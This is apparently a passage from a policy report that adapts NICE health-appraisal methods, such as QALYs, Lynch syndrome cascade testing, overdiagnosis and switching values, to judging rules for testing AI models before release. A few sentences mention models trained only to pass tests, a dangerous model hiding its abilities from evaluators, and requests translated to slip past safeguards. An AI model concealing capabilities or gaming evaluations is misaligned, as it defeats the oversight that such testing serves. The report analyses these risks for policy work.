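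Past data can't settle which pattern is right, because the largest disasters have rarely or never happened. Weitzman combined this ignorance with the assumption that losses hurt people more the poorer they become, without limit as they approach having nothing. Together, these made the expected benefit of protecting the future infinite. Capping how bad the worst outcome could be gave a finite answer, but it depended heavily on the cap. He thought economists should stop presenting ordinary cost-benefit results as if they were exact and pay more attention to insurance against the worst cases, but he did not conclude that society should spend everything on protection.

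William Nordhaus, in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), called Weitzman's point important but argued that his result holds only under limited conditions. The probability of extreme outcomes has to fall slowly enough, and the harm to people has to grow without limit as they lose their last resources. If either assumption fails, the expected loss can be finite and ordinary analysis still works. The second assumption also implies, contrary to how people behave, that they would give up almost everything to avoid even the tiniest chance of ruin.

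Nordhaus's reply removes the infinity but doesn't establish which finite number an analyst should use. In an appraisal of AI testing, a single assumption about the worst case could still determine the result. The committee should therefore see the net benefit calculated with and without catastrophic harm, and the probability of catastrophe at which its recommendation would change.

Supporters of precaution argue that some risks call for a different rule. In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues reserve such a rule for harms that could spread everywhere and that society could not recover from. They reason that small risks of ruin build up with repetition. If each of 100 model releases had an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one would be 63%. Unlike an ordinary loss, such a disaster may leave no later gains to offset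 it.

Precaution is less helpful when every option carries a serious risk. Holding back a model could delay a medical discovery or leave hospitals without a useful defence, and a rule against any option with even a small chance of disaster could forbid both releasing the model and withholding it. Precaution also doesn't establish that a particular test reduces the risk. If evaluators can't find the flaw, d is zero, and the test averts no harm however large H is.

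Others object to acting on speculative risks at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of disaster from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against. The investor Martin Casado argues that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand what risks AI adds to those of other computer systems.

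Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that waiting for evidence can prevent people from getting it. Developers hold much of the relevant information and have little reason to publish it. Microsoft, for example, never issued a public report explaining why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. Evidence also tends to accumulate on harms that are easy to measure or have already happened, but a record of success does not rule out a later disaster. The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on its tenth mission after nine successful ones.

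They add that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence as a way to delay regulation. This history is a reason to check who is asking for delay, but it doesn't show that the evidence on AI is sufficient. A company can be right that an estimate is weak even if it has a selfish motive for saying so.

Casper and colleagues criticise Bommasani and colleagues, but the two groups disagree less about testing than about what should follow from it. Bommasani and colleagues ask for strong evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies. A duty to test models and report the results commits a government to fairly little, and it produces the evidence that both groups want. A power to block a release can impose much larger costs. A regulator could therefore accept weaker evidence for the duty to test than for the power to block, and use the test results to decide whether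 the power to block is justified.

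## Effects beyond the patient or model tested

A test can help or harm people who never take it. Scanning one patient may delay another's scan, and a genetic result may show that a patient's relatives are also at risk. AI testing likewise affects rival developers, their users and the few people who know how to run the tests.

### Scanners, staff and waiting times

Suppose a new blood test sends 1,000 more people a year for a scan. An analyst can easily add the price of the scans to an economic model, but if the hospital's scanners are already full, other patients will wait longer. NICE therefore asks analysts to describe which services, used before or after the test, would become busier or quieter. They count the changes in physical units, such as days in hospital or visits to a GP, and multiply them by standard unit costs. If a test shortens a wait and so stops some patients' disease from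 progressing, analysts should include the health gain in the cost per QALY, or list it as an uncaptured benefit if they can't.

Unit costs are a poor guide when a service has no spare capacity. At £100 each, the 1,000 scans cost £100,000, equivalent to 5 QALYs at £20,000 per QALY. But if the hospital cannot add any scans, and 1,000 other patients have to wait and lose, say, 0.01 QALY each, the loss is 10 QALYs. Adding the two figures would count the same scans twice, because the hospital does no more scans than before and spends no more on them.

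NICE wants analysts to describe and quantify effects that the QALY doesn't capture. They should report any other result that indicates the size of the effect, such as the number of procedures avoided, and connect it to a clinical outcome if they can't connect it to QALYs.

A separate resource impact assessment estimates how a recommendation will affect NHS budgets and staff. NICE's *Assessing resource impact process manual* (2026) explains that the assessment usually covers three years, while an economic model may cover a lifetime. The assessment doesn't discount future costs, and it includes value added tax when the NHS has to pay it. It covers only direct consequences, so it leaves out the cost of treating an unrelated illness that a patient develops years after the test saved her life.

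The assessment also separates cash savings from freed capacity. If a test avoids 1,000 hospital days at £400 a day, an economic model records a saving of £400,000. But the hospital still pays for the ward and its nurses, so it may save almost no cash, although other patients can use the beds. A test can therefore be cost-effective and still leave a local service short of money. The economic and cash analyses describe many of the same costs in different ways, so a committee should not add them together.

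### Testing everyone with bowel cancer for Lynch syndrome

In one appraisal of testing for Lynch syndrome, most of the benefit went to people other than the patients tested. Lynch syndrome is an inherited fault in the genes that repair DNA, which raises the risk of bowel and endometrial (womb lining) cancer. Each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it. Carriers can have a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the bowel) every two years to prevent bowel cancer or find it early.

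When NICE began assessing tests for Lynch syndrome, hospitals usually tested only bowel cancer patients under 50, and only about half of centres did even that. Snowsill, Coelho and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular testing for Lynch syndrome in people with colorectal cancer*, compared ten testing strategies for one year's patients in England. Most began with a cheap test on the tumour and reserved the genetic test for patients whose results still suggested Lynch syndrome. The first test was either a stain that shows whether repair proteins are missing or a search for instability in short repeated stretches of DNA. Two further tests, BRAF and methylation, could identify tumours probably not inherited.

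The table compares five of the strategies with no testing.

| Tests before the genetic test | Extra cost | Extra QALYs | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein stain | £24.7 million | 1,965 | £12,553 |
| Protein stain, BRAF | £22.2 million | 1,925 | £11,553 |
| Protein stain, BRAF, methylation | £20.7 million | 1,885 | £11,008 |
| DNA instability, BRAF, methylation | £18.5 million | 1,669 | £11,076 |
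| None (genetic test for everyone) | £50.1 million | 1,935 | £25,884 |

The third strategy was the best choice at a threshold of £20,000 per QALY. Giving everyone the genetic test would cost £29.3 million more and gain only 50 more QALYs. Leaving out the methylation test would gain 40 more QALYs, but at £37,495 each.

NICE's *5 Committee discussion* chapter explains why the committee also accepted the fourth strategy. No study had directly compared the protein stain with the DNA instability test, and clinical experts considered them about equally accurate. The committee saw no clinical reason for an age limit. Lynch syndrome is less common among older patients, but so many more of them have bowel cancer that a similar number might benefit. NICE's *Molecular testing strategies for Lynch syndrome in people with colorectal cancer* therefore recommends offering testing to everyone with bowel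 cancer.

### What the relatives added

The model included 34,025 patients and six relatives for each, or 204,150 relatives. Lynch syndrome was present in 956 patients (2.8%) and 2,524 relatives. Relatives of patients with the syndrome were more likely to have it, at about 44%. They are also cheaper to test, because doctors already know which fault to look for. Testing a relative costs about £165, compared with £1,276 to examine all four genes in a patient.

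The next table shows how the best strategy's results changed with the assumptions. Net benefit is the QALYs gained minus the QALYs that the same money would have bought at £20,000 each.

| Assumption | Cost per QALY | Net benefit (QALYs) |
|---|---|---|
| No relatives | £17,921 | 46.9 |
| Six relatives per patient (base case) | £11,008 | 847.5 |
| Twelve relatives per patient | £10,068 | 1,648.1 |
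| Six relatives, but fewer patients accept genetic testing | £17,767 | 74.3 |

These figures imply that relatives received about 1,430 of the 1,885 QALYs, or 76%, and accounted for 94% of the net benefit. Testing would have been cost-effective at £20,000 per QALY even without counting relatives, so the recommendation didn't depend on them. But an ICER doesn't show the size of a benefit. Doubling the number of relatives almost doubled the net benefit but lowered the ICER by less than a tenth, because the extra relatives also needed tests and colonoscopies.

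In the base case, 77.7% of relatives accepted genetic counselling and 71.6% of those then accepted a test, so about 56% were tested. If all relatives accepted both, the net benefit would rise to 1,070 QALYs. If only half accepted each step, it would fall to 670.2. If only half of patients accepted each step, it would fall to 74.3 (last row of the table), because when a patient declines the test, doctors usually can't find her relatives either.

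In other countries, whether screening is worthwhile can depend on how many of each patient's relatives are included. *Swiss cost-effectiveness analysis of universal screening for Lynch syndrome* put the cost of sequencing every patient's DNA at 65,058 Swiss francs per QALY. When only two relatives were invited for each patient with the syndrome, the cost rose to 123,483 francs per QALY and the programme was no longer worthwhile. *When is Genomic Testing Cost-Effective?* lists studies whose assumptions ranged from 1.1 to 8 relatives tested per patient.

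Testing also created work for hospitals. Snowsill and colleagues expected that testing each year's group of patients would lead to about 10,000 additional colonoscopies among relatives who did not have Lynch syndrome. At £586 each, these would cost about £5.9 million before discounting. The model included that cost, but not the effect on other patients if colonoscopy services were already full. NICE's *4 Evidence* chapter reports that doubling the price of a colonoscopy raised the cost per QALY to £16,630.

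No study had followed people from testing to their final health outcomes, so all these benefits are estimates from a linked-evidence model. Even if colonoscopies prevented no bowel cancer and only found it earlier, the cost would be £19,194 per QALY, just under the £20,000 limit.

An appraisal that counts relatives should show how much of the result comes from them. *Incorporating Cascade Effects of Genetic Testing in Economic Evaluation* describes a study by Sie and colleagues that modelled patients and relatives separately, then added the results. Modelling them separately also makes it easier to avoid counting a relative twice. For example, if NICE appraised testing women with endometrial cancer for Lynch syndrome, the analysts would have to exclude relatives already found through bowel cancer testing.

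### Overdiagnosis

Overdiagnosis means finding a real disease that would never have harmed the patient. Unlike a false alarm, the test result is correct. But the patient goes through treatment she didn't need, and neither she nor her doctor can tell.

A well-documented example is South Korea, where thyroid screening with ultrasound became widespread from the late 1990s. According to NEJM Journal Watch, diagnoses of thyroid cancer rose 15-fold, while deaths from the disease did not change. Surgical complications, including vocal cord paralysis, rose substantially. MDedge's *Summaries of Must-Read Clinical Literature, Guidelines, and FDA Actions* reports that new cases per year rose from 6.4 to 40.7 per 100,000 people between 1999 and 2008, and that tumours smaller than 20 mm made up 94.4% of the increase.

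Gilbert Welch, one of the researchers who drew attention to the Korean figures, gave a reason to doubt that the rise in diagnoses came from a real epidemic in which screening prevented the extra deaths. In that case, he argued in The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, deaths might fall or rise slowly, but they would be unlikely to stay perfectly flat. ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic* reports an estimate that about 90% of the thyroid cancers found in Korean women from 2003 to 2007 were overdiagnosed.

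Overdiagnosis can also make screening look successful. Suppose 10 people have a dangerous cancer and 3 of them die, so the survival rate is 70%. If screening also finds 90 harmless cancers, 3 of 100 patients die and the survival rate rises to 97%, though nobody has lived longer. The higher rate may then persuade more people to have the test.

Diagnosing and treating less also carries a risk. In Asia Business Daily's *There Is No "Good Cancer"... Mortality Rate Rises for This Cancer*, Korean researchers report that thyroid cancer deaths rose after 2015 and suggest that the diagnosis and treatment criteria adopted after the controversy should be improved.

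Overdiagnosis in AI testing is the correct detection of a dangerous ability that no attacker would have used. Safeguards against that ability then burden users without preventing harm. The detection still raises the testing regime's count of dangerous models, which is another reason not to judge a regime by that count.

### Who gains and who pays

A test can have a positive net benefit overall and still leave one group worse off. Suppose a test gains 100 QALYs, of which 75 go to the richer half of the population because they are more likely to attend. Paying for the test displaces care that would have produced 80 QALYs, split equally between the halves. The population gains 20 QALYs, but the richer half gains 35 and the poorer half loses 15.

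Analysts make this calculation explicit in distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA). They estimate the gains and the displaced care for each group, and may then give more weight to health gains for people who are worse off. In this example, the test stops being worthwhile if a QALY for the poorer half counts more than about 2.3 times (35 ÷ 15) as much as one for the richer half.

NICE's external assessment groups do not do distributional cost-effectiveness analysis (DCEA) for HealthTech guidance, although companies may submit one. This spares the groups an analysis that needs data on who would use a test and who would lose other care. But a company has little reason to submit an analysis showing that its product would widen inequality, so the committee may mostly see favourable ones.

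NICE has given some groups priority in other programmes. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* (Charlton, 2021) describes rules that in effect raised the threshold to £50,000 per QALY for some life-extending treatments for terminally ill people. Charlton found that NICE's published principles did little to explain the value judgements behind such rules. NICE's current methods for other technologies include a formal adjustment for severe conditions, but NICE is not applying it to HealthTech guidance for now. Committees must therefore weigh severity through discussion, which is flexible but hard for outsiders to check.

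An appraisal of AI testing could include a simple distributional analysis that lists the costs and averted harm for each country, for large and small developers, and for groups of potential victims. Even without giving some groups more weight than others, this would show whether those who bear the costs are the ones who benefit.

### How developers and users respond to AI tests

A developer that knows what a test contains can train its model to pass. If the test closely resembles the real danger, this training may remove the danger. But if the model only learns to refuse the requests in the test, similar requests will still work, and the test will detect fewer flaws in later models. In the earlier cyber example, testers found 60% of flaws and the regime averted £4.8 million of harm per model. If this kind of training reduced detection to 40%, the regime would avert £3.2 million. Evaluators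 can estimate the effect by comparing scores on published tasks with scores on new, secret tasks of the same difficulty.

Safeguards on a tested model, like delays, may send users to an untested one. Models with published weights are only months behind closed ones, so substitutes are often available. Suppose 40% of the attackers the safeguards stop move to an untested model that is three-quarters as useful to them. The regime then loses 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of its benefit, which falls from £4.8 million to about £3.4 million. Nobody has reliable records of where attackers go, so an appraisal should use a range of estimates.

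A test result can lead people to trust AI models more than the evidence supports. After a model passes an official cyber test, a hospital may let it answer questions about medicines, which the test did not cover, or trust the same company's untested models. Researchers could show a certificate to half of a group of users and measure whether they check the model's answers less often than the other half. This would show whether behaviour changed, but not how much harm the change causes, so for now an appraisal can only describe this effect.

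### Small firms and scarce evaluators

Fixed costs are a greater burden for small developers. The Future Society estimated that compliance took about nineteen times as large a share of investment for the smallest models as for the largest. If small firms leave the market, users may face higher prices and fewer choices. Illinois avoids much of this problem by covering only companies with large revenues, but exempting smaller companies also leaves more untested models for users to move to.

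Evaluators, like radiologists, are scarce. When a service is near capacity, a small increase in demand can greatly lengthen waits. Suppose an institute can test an average of two models a month, and that arrivals and testing times vary at random. If developers submit an average of 1.6 models a month, the standard formula for a single queue gives an average wait of two months before testing starts. If a new rule raises submissions to 1.8 a month, the average wait rises to four and a half months.

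A new rule may also draw evaluators away from other safety research. Their salaries already reflect much of the value of that research, because an employer has to pay roughly what evaluators could earn elsewhere. An appraisal should therefore add only the value that salaries don't reflect, such as the benefit of published research to other laboratories.

### Findings that help with other models

A finding about one AI model can help the developers of related models, much as a genetic test result can help a patient's relatives. Models built from the same base model, or trained in a similar way, may share a flaw. Suppose a finding averts £10 million of harm from the model tested, and six related models each have a 30% chance of having the same flaw, which would do the same harm in each. If half of their developers check for the flaw and fix it, the finding averts another 6 × 0.3 × 0.5 × £10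 million = £9 million of harm on average.

As with Lynch syndrome, much of this benefit depends on uptake. A developer gains little by helping its rivals and may not want to publicise flaws in its own model, so the benefit may depend on a public evaluator or a duty to share findings. Sharing can also help attackers, who may learn of a flaw before every developer has fixed it.

Knowledge about testing can be shared more safely. AISI found that a small computing budget can make a capable model look safe. This finding is useful to every evaluator, though its monetary value is hard to estimate.

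### Languages and countries the tests miss

A regulator will naturally test in its own language and for the threats that concern its own country. If a model's safeguards work less well in other languages, the results will overstate its safety there. Suppose 70% of a model's use is in languages where the tests detect 60% of flaws, and 30% is in languages where they detect 20%. On average, the tests then detect 48% of flaws. If, as before, developers act on half of the findings and fixes remove 80% of the harm, the regime averts 24% of the harm for the first group of users but only 8% for the second.

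Evaluators can measure part of this gap by translating the same tasks and having fluent speakers check the translations. Harm is harder to estimate in countries that keep few records of fraud or cyberattacks. The gap may also affect people in countries the tests cover, because an attacker can translate a request into whichever language gets past the safeguards.

### Counting each effect once

The table suggests how an appraisal could treat these effects and where it might count one twice.

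| Effect | Treatment | Risk of double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning to the test | Count the fall in detection | Lowering detection, then subtracting a separate loss |
| Moving to untested models | Count, using a wide range | Already included in the estimate of how well fixes work |
| Burden on small firms | Count compliance costs; describe lost competition | Adding the higher prices that pass those costs on to users |
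| Shortage of evaluators | Count the longer wait; describe most lost research | Already included in the cost of delayed release |
| Findings reused for other models | Count fixes that somebody can trace to the finding | Crediting the same fix to the other model's own test |
| Misplaced trust | Describe until someone measures it | Overlap with false reassurance about the tested model |
| Languages and countries not covered | Count differences in detection; describe unrecorded harm | Already included in average detection |

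Analysts can check for double counting by removing one effect from the model and seeing which figures change. If removing the longer wait changes both the cost of delay and a separate line for the shortage of evaluators, they should delete one of those lines.

Effects can also overlap even when each is counted only once. In the cyber example, tuning alone would reduce the £4.8 million benefit by £1.6 million, and attackers moving to another model would reduce it by 30%, or £1.44 million. Attackers have a reason to move only if the safeguards stop them, and after tuning the safeguards prevent only £3.2 million of harm. The 30% should therefore come off £3.2 million, which gives a benefit of £2.24 million. Subtracting both reductions from £4.8 million gives £1.76 million, which is too low.

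## A worked appraisal of an AI testing requirement

Suppose a government is considering a rule that outsiders must test every large AI model before its release. Every figure in this example is invented, and none comes from the earlier cyber example. All amounts are averages per release.

Without the rule, developers run their own tests, but 5% of releases still have a serious flaw. Each such flaw would cause $2 billion of harm. The required tests find 60% of these flaws and clear 90% of sound models. Developers act on every alarm, and fixing a flaw averts 80% of its harm. The tests cost $5 million and delay every release by two weeks. Any alarm, true or false, adds eight weeks. Each week of delay costs $10 million.

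| Line | Calculation | Amount per release |
|---|---|---|
| Harm averted | 5% × 60% × 80% × $2 billion | $48 million |
| Testing | Price of the tests | −$5 million |
| Routine delay | 2 weeks × $10 million | −$20 million |
| Delay after alarms | 12.5% × 8 weeks × $10 million | −$10 million |
| Net benefit | | $13 million |

The 12.5% consists of true alarms on 3% of releases (5% × 60%) and false alarms on 9.5% (95% × 10%). About three in four alarms are therefore false, and the delays from false alarms cost $7.6 million per release, more than the tests themselves.

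Results for individual models differ widely from the average. In 3% of releases, the tests find a real flaw, and the rule averts $1.6 billion of harm at a cost of $105 million. In the other 97%, the rule has no benefit and costs $25 million, or $105 million after a false alarm. Most developers would therefore see only the rule's cost, even though it is worth having overall.

The result also depends on developers acting on alarms. If they ignored half of them, the harm averted would fall to $24 million and the cost of delay after alarms to $5 million, so the rule would lose $6 million per release. It would break even if developers acted on about 66% of alarms.

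### Switching values

HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* requires analysts to calculate switching values for their preferred option. An analyst finds a switching value by setting the net benefit to zero and solving for a single input.

Let p be the share of releases with a serious flaw. In millions of dollars, the harm averted is 960p, the delay after alarms costs 8 + 40p, and testing and routine delay cost 25 regardless of p. The net benefit is therefore 920p − 33, which is positive only when p is above about 3.6%.

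To find the break-even cost of a week's delay, the analyst first calculates the average delay, which is 2 + 12.5% × 8 = 3 weeks. If each week costs w million dollars, the net benefit is 43 − 3w million dollars, which becomes negative when a week costs more than about $14.3 million. The same method gives the other values in the table.

| Input | Value in the example | Switching value |
|---|---|---|
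| Releases with a serious flaw | 5% | 3.6% |
| Harm from each flaw | $2 billion | $1.46 billion |
| Share of harm that a fix averts | 80% | 58% |
| Sensitivity of the tests | 60% | 43% |
| Specificity of the tests | 90% | 73% |
| Cost of a week's delay | $10 million | $14.3 million |
| Routine delay | 2 weeks | 3.3 weeks |
| Price of the tests | $5 million | $18 million |

The price of the tests could more than triple without changing the decision, so the committee would gain little from debating it at length. The flaw rate matters much more, but it is hard to estimate. Even if somebody could establish for certain which past releases were flawed, it would take a sample of about 900 releases to distinguish a rate of 5% from 3.6% with the usual 95% confidence.

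Each of these switching values assumes that every other input is right. If the flaw rate, the harm from each flaw and the share that a fix averts were each 10% lower, the net benefit would fall to $0.2 million. HM Treasury also tells analysts to correct for optimism by raising cost estimates and lowering benefit estimates, ideally in line with how wrong past forecasts were. In this example, raising every cost and lowering the benefit by about 16% would eliminate the net benefit.

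Effects beyond the tested model could do the same. Suppose the 80% figure for fixes leaves out attackers who switch to untested models, and 30% of the averted harm happens anyway because of them. The harm averted then falls to $33.6 million, and the rule costs $1.4 million more per release than the harm it averts. If developers of related models also used the findings to avert another $5 million of harm, the net benefit would be $3.6 million.

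### Changing the design of the rule

Routine delay is the largest cost in the example. If the testers could work while the developer did its other pre-release checks, they might not delay sound models at all. The net benefit compared with having no rule would then rise from $13 million to $33 million per release, a gain of $20 million, which is more than the original rule is worth.

| Design | Net benefit per release |
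|---|---|
| No rule | $0 |
| Rule as proposed | $13 million |
| Specificity raised to 95% | $16.8 million |
| Delay after an alarm cut to four weeks | $18 million |
| Sensitivity raised to 70% | $20.6 million |
| No routine delay | $33 million |

These figures exclude the cost of making each change. Testing earlier could also miss flaws in the final version, because the developer may alter the model after the tests. But it would still be better than the original rule unless the tests' sensitivity fell from 60% to below 34%.

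Removing the routine delay also makes the decision less sensitive to disputed inputs. The rule's benefits would exceed its costs as long as at least 1.4% of releases were flawed, or a week of delay cost less than $43 million. A committee that votes only on the original proposal could therefore reject testing because of a delay it could have removed.

### A small chance of a very large loss

Suppose each release also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, which is an expected loss of $100 million. If the rule averts 48% of this loss, the same share as for ordinary harm, it adds $48 million to the benefits, as much as the ordinary harm averted. The net benefit then rises from $13 million to $61 million.

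Including the catastrophic loss doesn't change the decision in the example, because the rule already gains money without it. It would change the decision if a week of delay cost $20 million. The rule would then lose $17 million per release on ordinary harm alone, but gain $31 million with the catastrophic loss included. If the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 100,000 instead, with the same cost of delay, the rule would lose $12.2 million.

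Published estimates of catastrophic risk from AI differ too much to settle which probability is right. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses 75% as the upper end of its range for the chance of catastrophe during a period of very rapid AI progress, and repeats the calculation with 25%, 10% and 5%. The highest of these figures is fifteen times the lowest. They also cover the whole period, so a committee can't use them as the chance of catastrophe per release.

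A committee can first convert the probability per release into annual and 20-year probabilities. With 50 releases a year, a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per release means about a 0.5% chance each year, or 9.5% over 20 years. Members can compare these figures with other forecasts more easily than they can judge the risk of a single release.

The next step is to calculate the probability of disaster at which the decision changes. When a week costs $20 million, the rule has to avert $17 million of expected catastrophic loss to break even. At 48% of $1 trillion, that requires about a 1 in 28,000 chance of disaster per release. The committee then only needs to decide whether the true chance is higher or lower. HM Treasury recommends a similar calculation for benefits that nobody can price, and asks analysts to use past evidence to explain whether the required value is likely. The committee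 will have to rely mostly on judgement because the disaster has never happened.

It should also question the 48%. A test that finds ordinary flaws may miss the rare model that could cause a catastrophe, especially if that model hides its abilities. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, the rule would have to avert at least 17% of the catastrophic loss to break even.

Another approach is to report catastrophic risk separately from other costs and benefits. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator that promises to limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and the delay to AI development. Whether the regulator can keep both promises depends on how quickly safety research reduces the danger, a rate nobody has measured.

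Without any protection, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger about 5.8 times. At the assumed rate of progress, this takes at least 17.2 months, even with all the developer's computing devoted to safety. Nobody has measured the actual rate. The regulator allows 30 months in total, so the rate must be at least 57% of the assumed one (17.2 ÷ 30), which is its switching value.

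One policy in the model reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% at full speed to 8%, but customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan doesn't convert the risk into money, so readers can decide whether the reduction is worth that loss. The 75% is a judgement taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

With separate reporting, the committee still has to decide. If the result depends on the chance of catastrophe, the committee should first look for a design whose benefits exceed its costs without counting catastrophe. When a week of delay costs $20 million, the rule without routine delay has a net benefit of $23 million counting only ordinary harm, so members who disagree about catastrophe could still agree on that version.

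If no such design exists, the committee should state what probability it relied on and use the same one when it considers other protections. For example, if stronger defences would avert the same catastrophic loss for less money, it should prefer them. Leaving catastrophe out of the calculation amounts to setting its probability at zero.

### How either side could rig the table

An analyst can reverse the result using assumptions that each look reasonable. In the next table, a supporter and an opponent of the rule each change three inputs by no more than 25%.

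| | Original | Supporter | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases with a serious flaw | 5% | 6% | 4% |
| Harm from each flaw | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Cost of a week's delay | $10 million | $8 million | $12 million |
| Harm averted | $48 million | $72 million | $28.8 million |
| Testing | −$5 million | −$5 million | −$5 million |
| Routine delay | −$20 million | −$16 million | −$24 million |
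| Delay after alarms | −$10 million | −$8.3 million | −$11.5 million |
| Net benefit | $13 million | $42.7 million | −$11.7 million |

The chance of catastrophe is much easier to manipulate. A supporter who raised it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would increase the catastrophic loss averted from $48 million to $480 million per release, which would outweigh every other line. An opponent could leave it out as too speculative, or report the most likely harm instead of the expected harm. The most likely harm from any one release is zero, because 95% of releases have no serious flaw. Confidence intervals can also leave out rare disasters, since even a 99.9% interval would normally exclude a 1 in 10,000 event.

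An analyst can present the result misleadingly even with sound inputs. Dividing the benefit of $48 million by the total cost of $35 million gives a benefit-cost ratio of about 1.4. If a supporter instead subtracts the $30 million cost of delay from the benefits, the ratio becomes $18 million ÷ $5 million, or 3.6. The net benefit is $13 million either way. HM Treasury warns about this ambiguity and says officials should not reject a proposal just because its ratio is below a fixed value.

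With real data, the choice of starting figure can matter even more. Anterola and colleagues estimated $67.9 billion of added cyber harm by starting from total losses of $500 billion a year. Starting instead from the $16.6 billion of losses reported to the FBI in 2024, which they treat as a lower bound, would give about $2.3 billion.

They therefore make a firm claim only about unrestricted public access to a highly capable model, which exceeds their $1 billion benchmark throughout their range for total losses. They treat their conclusion about access for vetted users as uncertain because it depends on the starting figure. An appraisal of AI testing could likewise separate its firm conclusions from its uncertain ones.

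A dispute over California's privacy rules shows how selectively people can use an official appraisal. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) examined proposals that included cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and rules on automated decisions. According to CalChamber (2025), which represents businesses, Behnke and colleagues estimated that the proposals would cost $3.5 billion in the first full year and an average of $1.08 billion a year over ten years, but concluded that the long-term benefits would be greater.

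Capitol Matrix Consulting (2024) argued that the assessment's cost estimates were too low, partly because they left out how businesses and consumers would respond to the rules. It attributed $2.1 billion of the first-year cost to the audits. CalChamber's *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024) reported that Capitol Matrix also thought the assessment underestimated what auditors and employees are paid. Capitol Matrix also said the claimed benefits rested on an arithmetical error and speculative assumptions.

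State legislators then objected to the rules in a letter that the National Law Review quotes. The quoted passage gives the first-year cost, the later annual costs and 98,000 initial job losses, but no benefits. A supporter could equally have quoted the benefits and the lower ten-year average.

Appraisals sponsored by industry also tend to reach more favourable results. Xie and Zhou (2022), in *Industry sponsorship bias in cost effectiveness analysis*, examined studies of medical products published between 1976 and 2021. Among the 5,877 studies in which the product cost more and did more good than the alternative, the cost per QALY was 33% lower when industry had sponsored the study. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, a review of studies of cholesterol-lowering drugs, found that every company-sponsored study reached a favourable conclusion about the company's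 drug.

This could happen without any dishonesty by the sponsored analysts, because companies may pay for studies mainly when they expect a good result, or publish only the favourable ones. But a bias of that size would reverse the result of the AI example. Costs in that example are 73% of benefits, and if that ratio were a third too low, the correct figure would be about 109%.

### A checklist for judging an appraisal

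*Facilitating bias in cost-effectiveness analysis* argues against relying on a reporting checklist for health economists, because a complete report can still rest on biased assumptions. The checks below therefore test whether the result would hold under different assumptions. A reader with little time should start with the first four, because a mistake in any of them can easily reverse the decision.

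| Check | How it could matter |
|---|---|
| Does the flaw rate exclude flaws that developers would have caught anyway? | If the rate before developers' own tests were 10%, using it would raise the example's net benefit to $59 million |
| Is there evidence that developers act on alarms? | The example loses money if they act on fewer than 66% |
| Is the cost of delay based on the gain over models people already have? | Using the total value of AI would greatly overstate the loss |
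| Do the costs and benefits cover the same people? | Counting all the costs but only a quarter of the averted harm would turn a gain of $13 million into a loss of $23 million |
| Does each effect appear only once? | What users would pay for a model already includes the developer's revenue from them |
| Are there switching values, including for several inputs changing together? | Three errors of 10% remove almost all the net benefit |
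| Does the recommended option lie at the edge of the range the analyst allowed? | Commey found a best early-access period of 1.72 years with a two-year maximum, and warned against treating it as a recommendation |
| Did the analyst compare different designs? | Removing routine delay adds $20 million |
| Is catastrophic harm on a separate line, with the probability needed to change the decision? | One uncertain number could otherwise determine the total |
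| Who paid, and can an outsider rerun the model? | NICE may disregard a company's economic model if it doesn't run fully in standard software |

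## Deciding when the evidence is thin

The testing rule in the worked appraisal pays for itself only if more than 3.6% of releases have a serious flaw, and nobody has measured that rate. A committee in this position has options between adopting the rule permanently and rejecting it. Health agencies use several such options, and health economists have methods for deciding when to wait, what further evidence is worth and how soon to test again.

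### Between yes and no

The four possible outcomes of a NICE appraisal differ in the evidence they need and in who pays.

| Answer | When it applies | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Routine use | The evidence shows benefit and value for money | The NHS |
| Use while evidence is collected | The test could plausibly be worth its cost, and the risks are manageable | The NHS pays for the test; the company arranges funding for the research |
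| Use only in research | Too little evidence to justify NHS funding | The company, research grants or other money from outside the core NHS budget |
| No use | The test doesn't offer benefit or value, and more evidence is unlikely to change that | Nobody |

A conditional recommendation lets the NHS use a test for a fixed period while its maker collects specified evidence. Most of these recommendations come from early-use appraisals, where analysts can review the evidence quickly, rely on intermediate outcomes and build a simplified model. The committee considers whether the test could meet a need that current care doesn't, whether it could be worth its cost and whether the NHS can manage the risks. The committee has to be more confident of the test's value if the NHS would be unable to recover large costs after it stopped using the test.

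The permission normally lasts up to three years from publication. Shortly before the committee first meets, NICE checks whether research could resolve the main uncertainties in that time. The committee then lists the gaps that matter most to the later decision, and NICE publishes a plan for filling them. NICE contacts the company after six months, after a year and then annually. It can withdraw the recommendation at any point, for example if the company isn't collecting evidence or if the studies won't answer the question. When the research is complete, NICE appraises the test again for routine use.

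A company usually wants to keep its recommendation, so the threat of withdrawal gives it a reason to finish the research.

### AI software for chest X-rays

NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI)-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023) examined 14 products for patients whose GP had sent them for an X-ray. GPs sometimes wait a long time for a report because hospitals have too few people to read the images. Software could move suspicious images to the front of the queue, so patients with cancer get a CT scan and start treatment sooner.

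The committee found no evidence for 10 of the 14 products. Six studies compared a specialist using the software with a specialist working alone, but in all six it was unclear where the patients had come from. Five others tested the software by itself, although the NHS may use these products only alongside a clinician. Only one of the 11 studies was known to cover patients referred by GPs. Hospital patients are more likely to have advanced disease, which is easier to see, so accuracy among them may not hold for patients referred by GPs. All 11 studies were retrospective, and some had excluded poor-quality images or small nodules.

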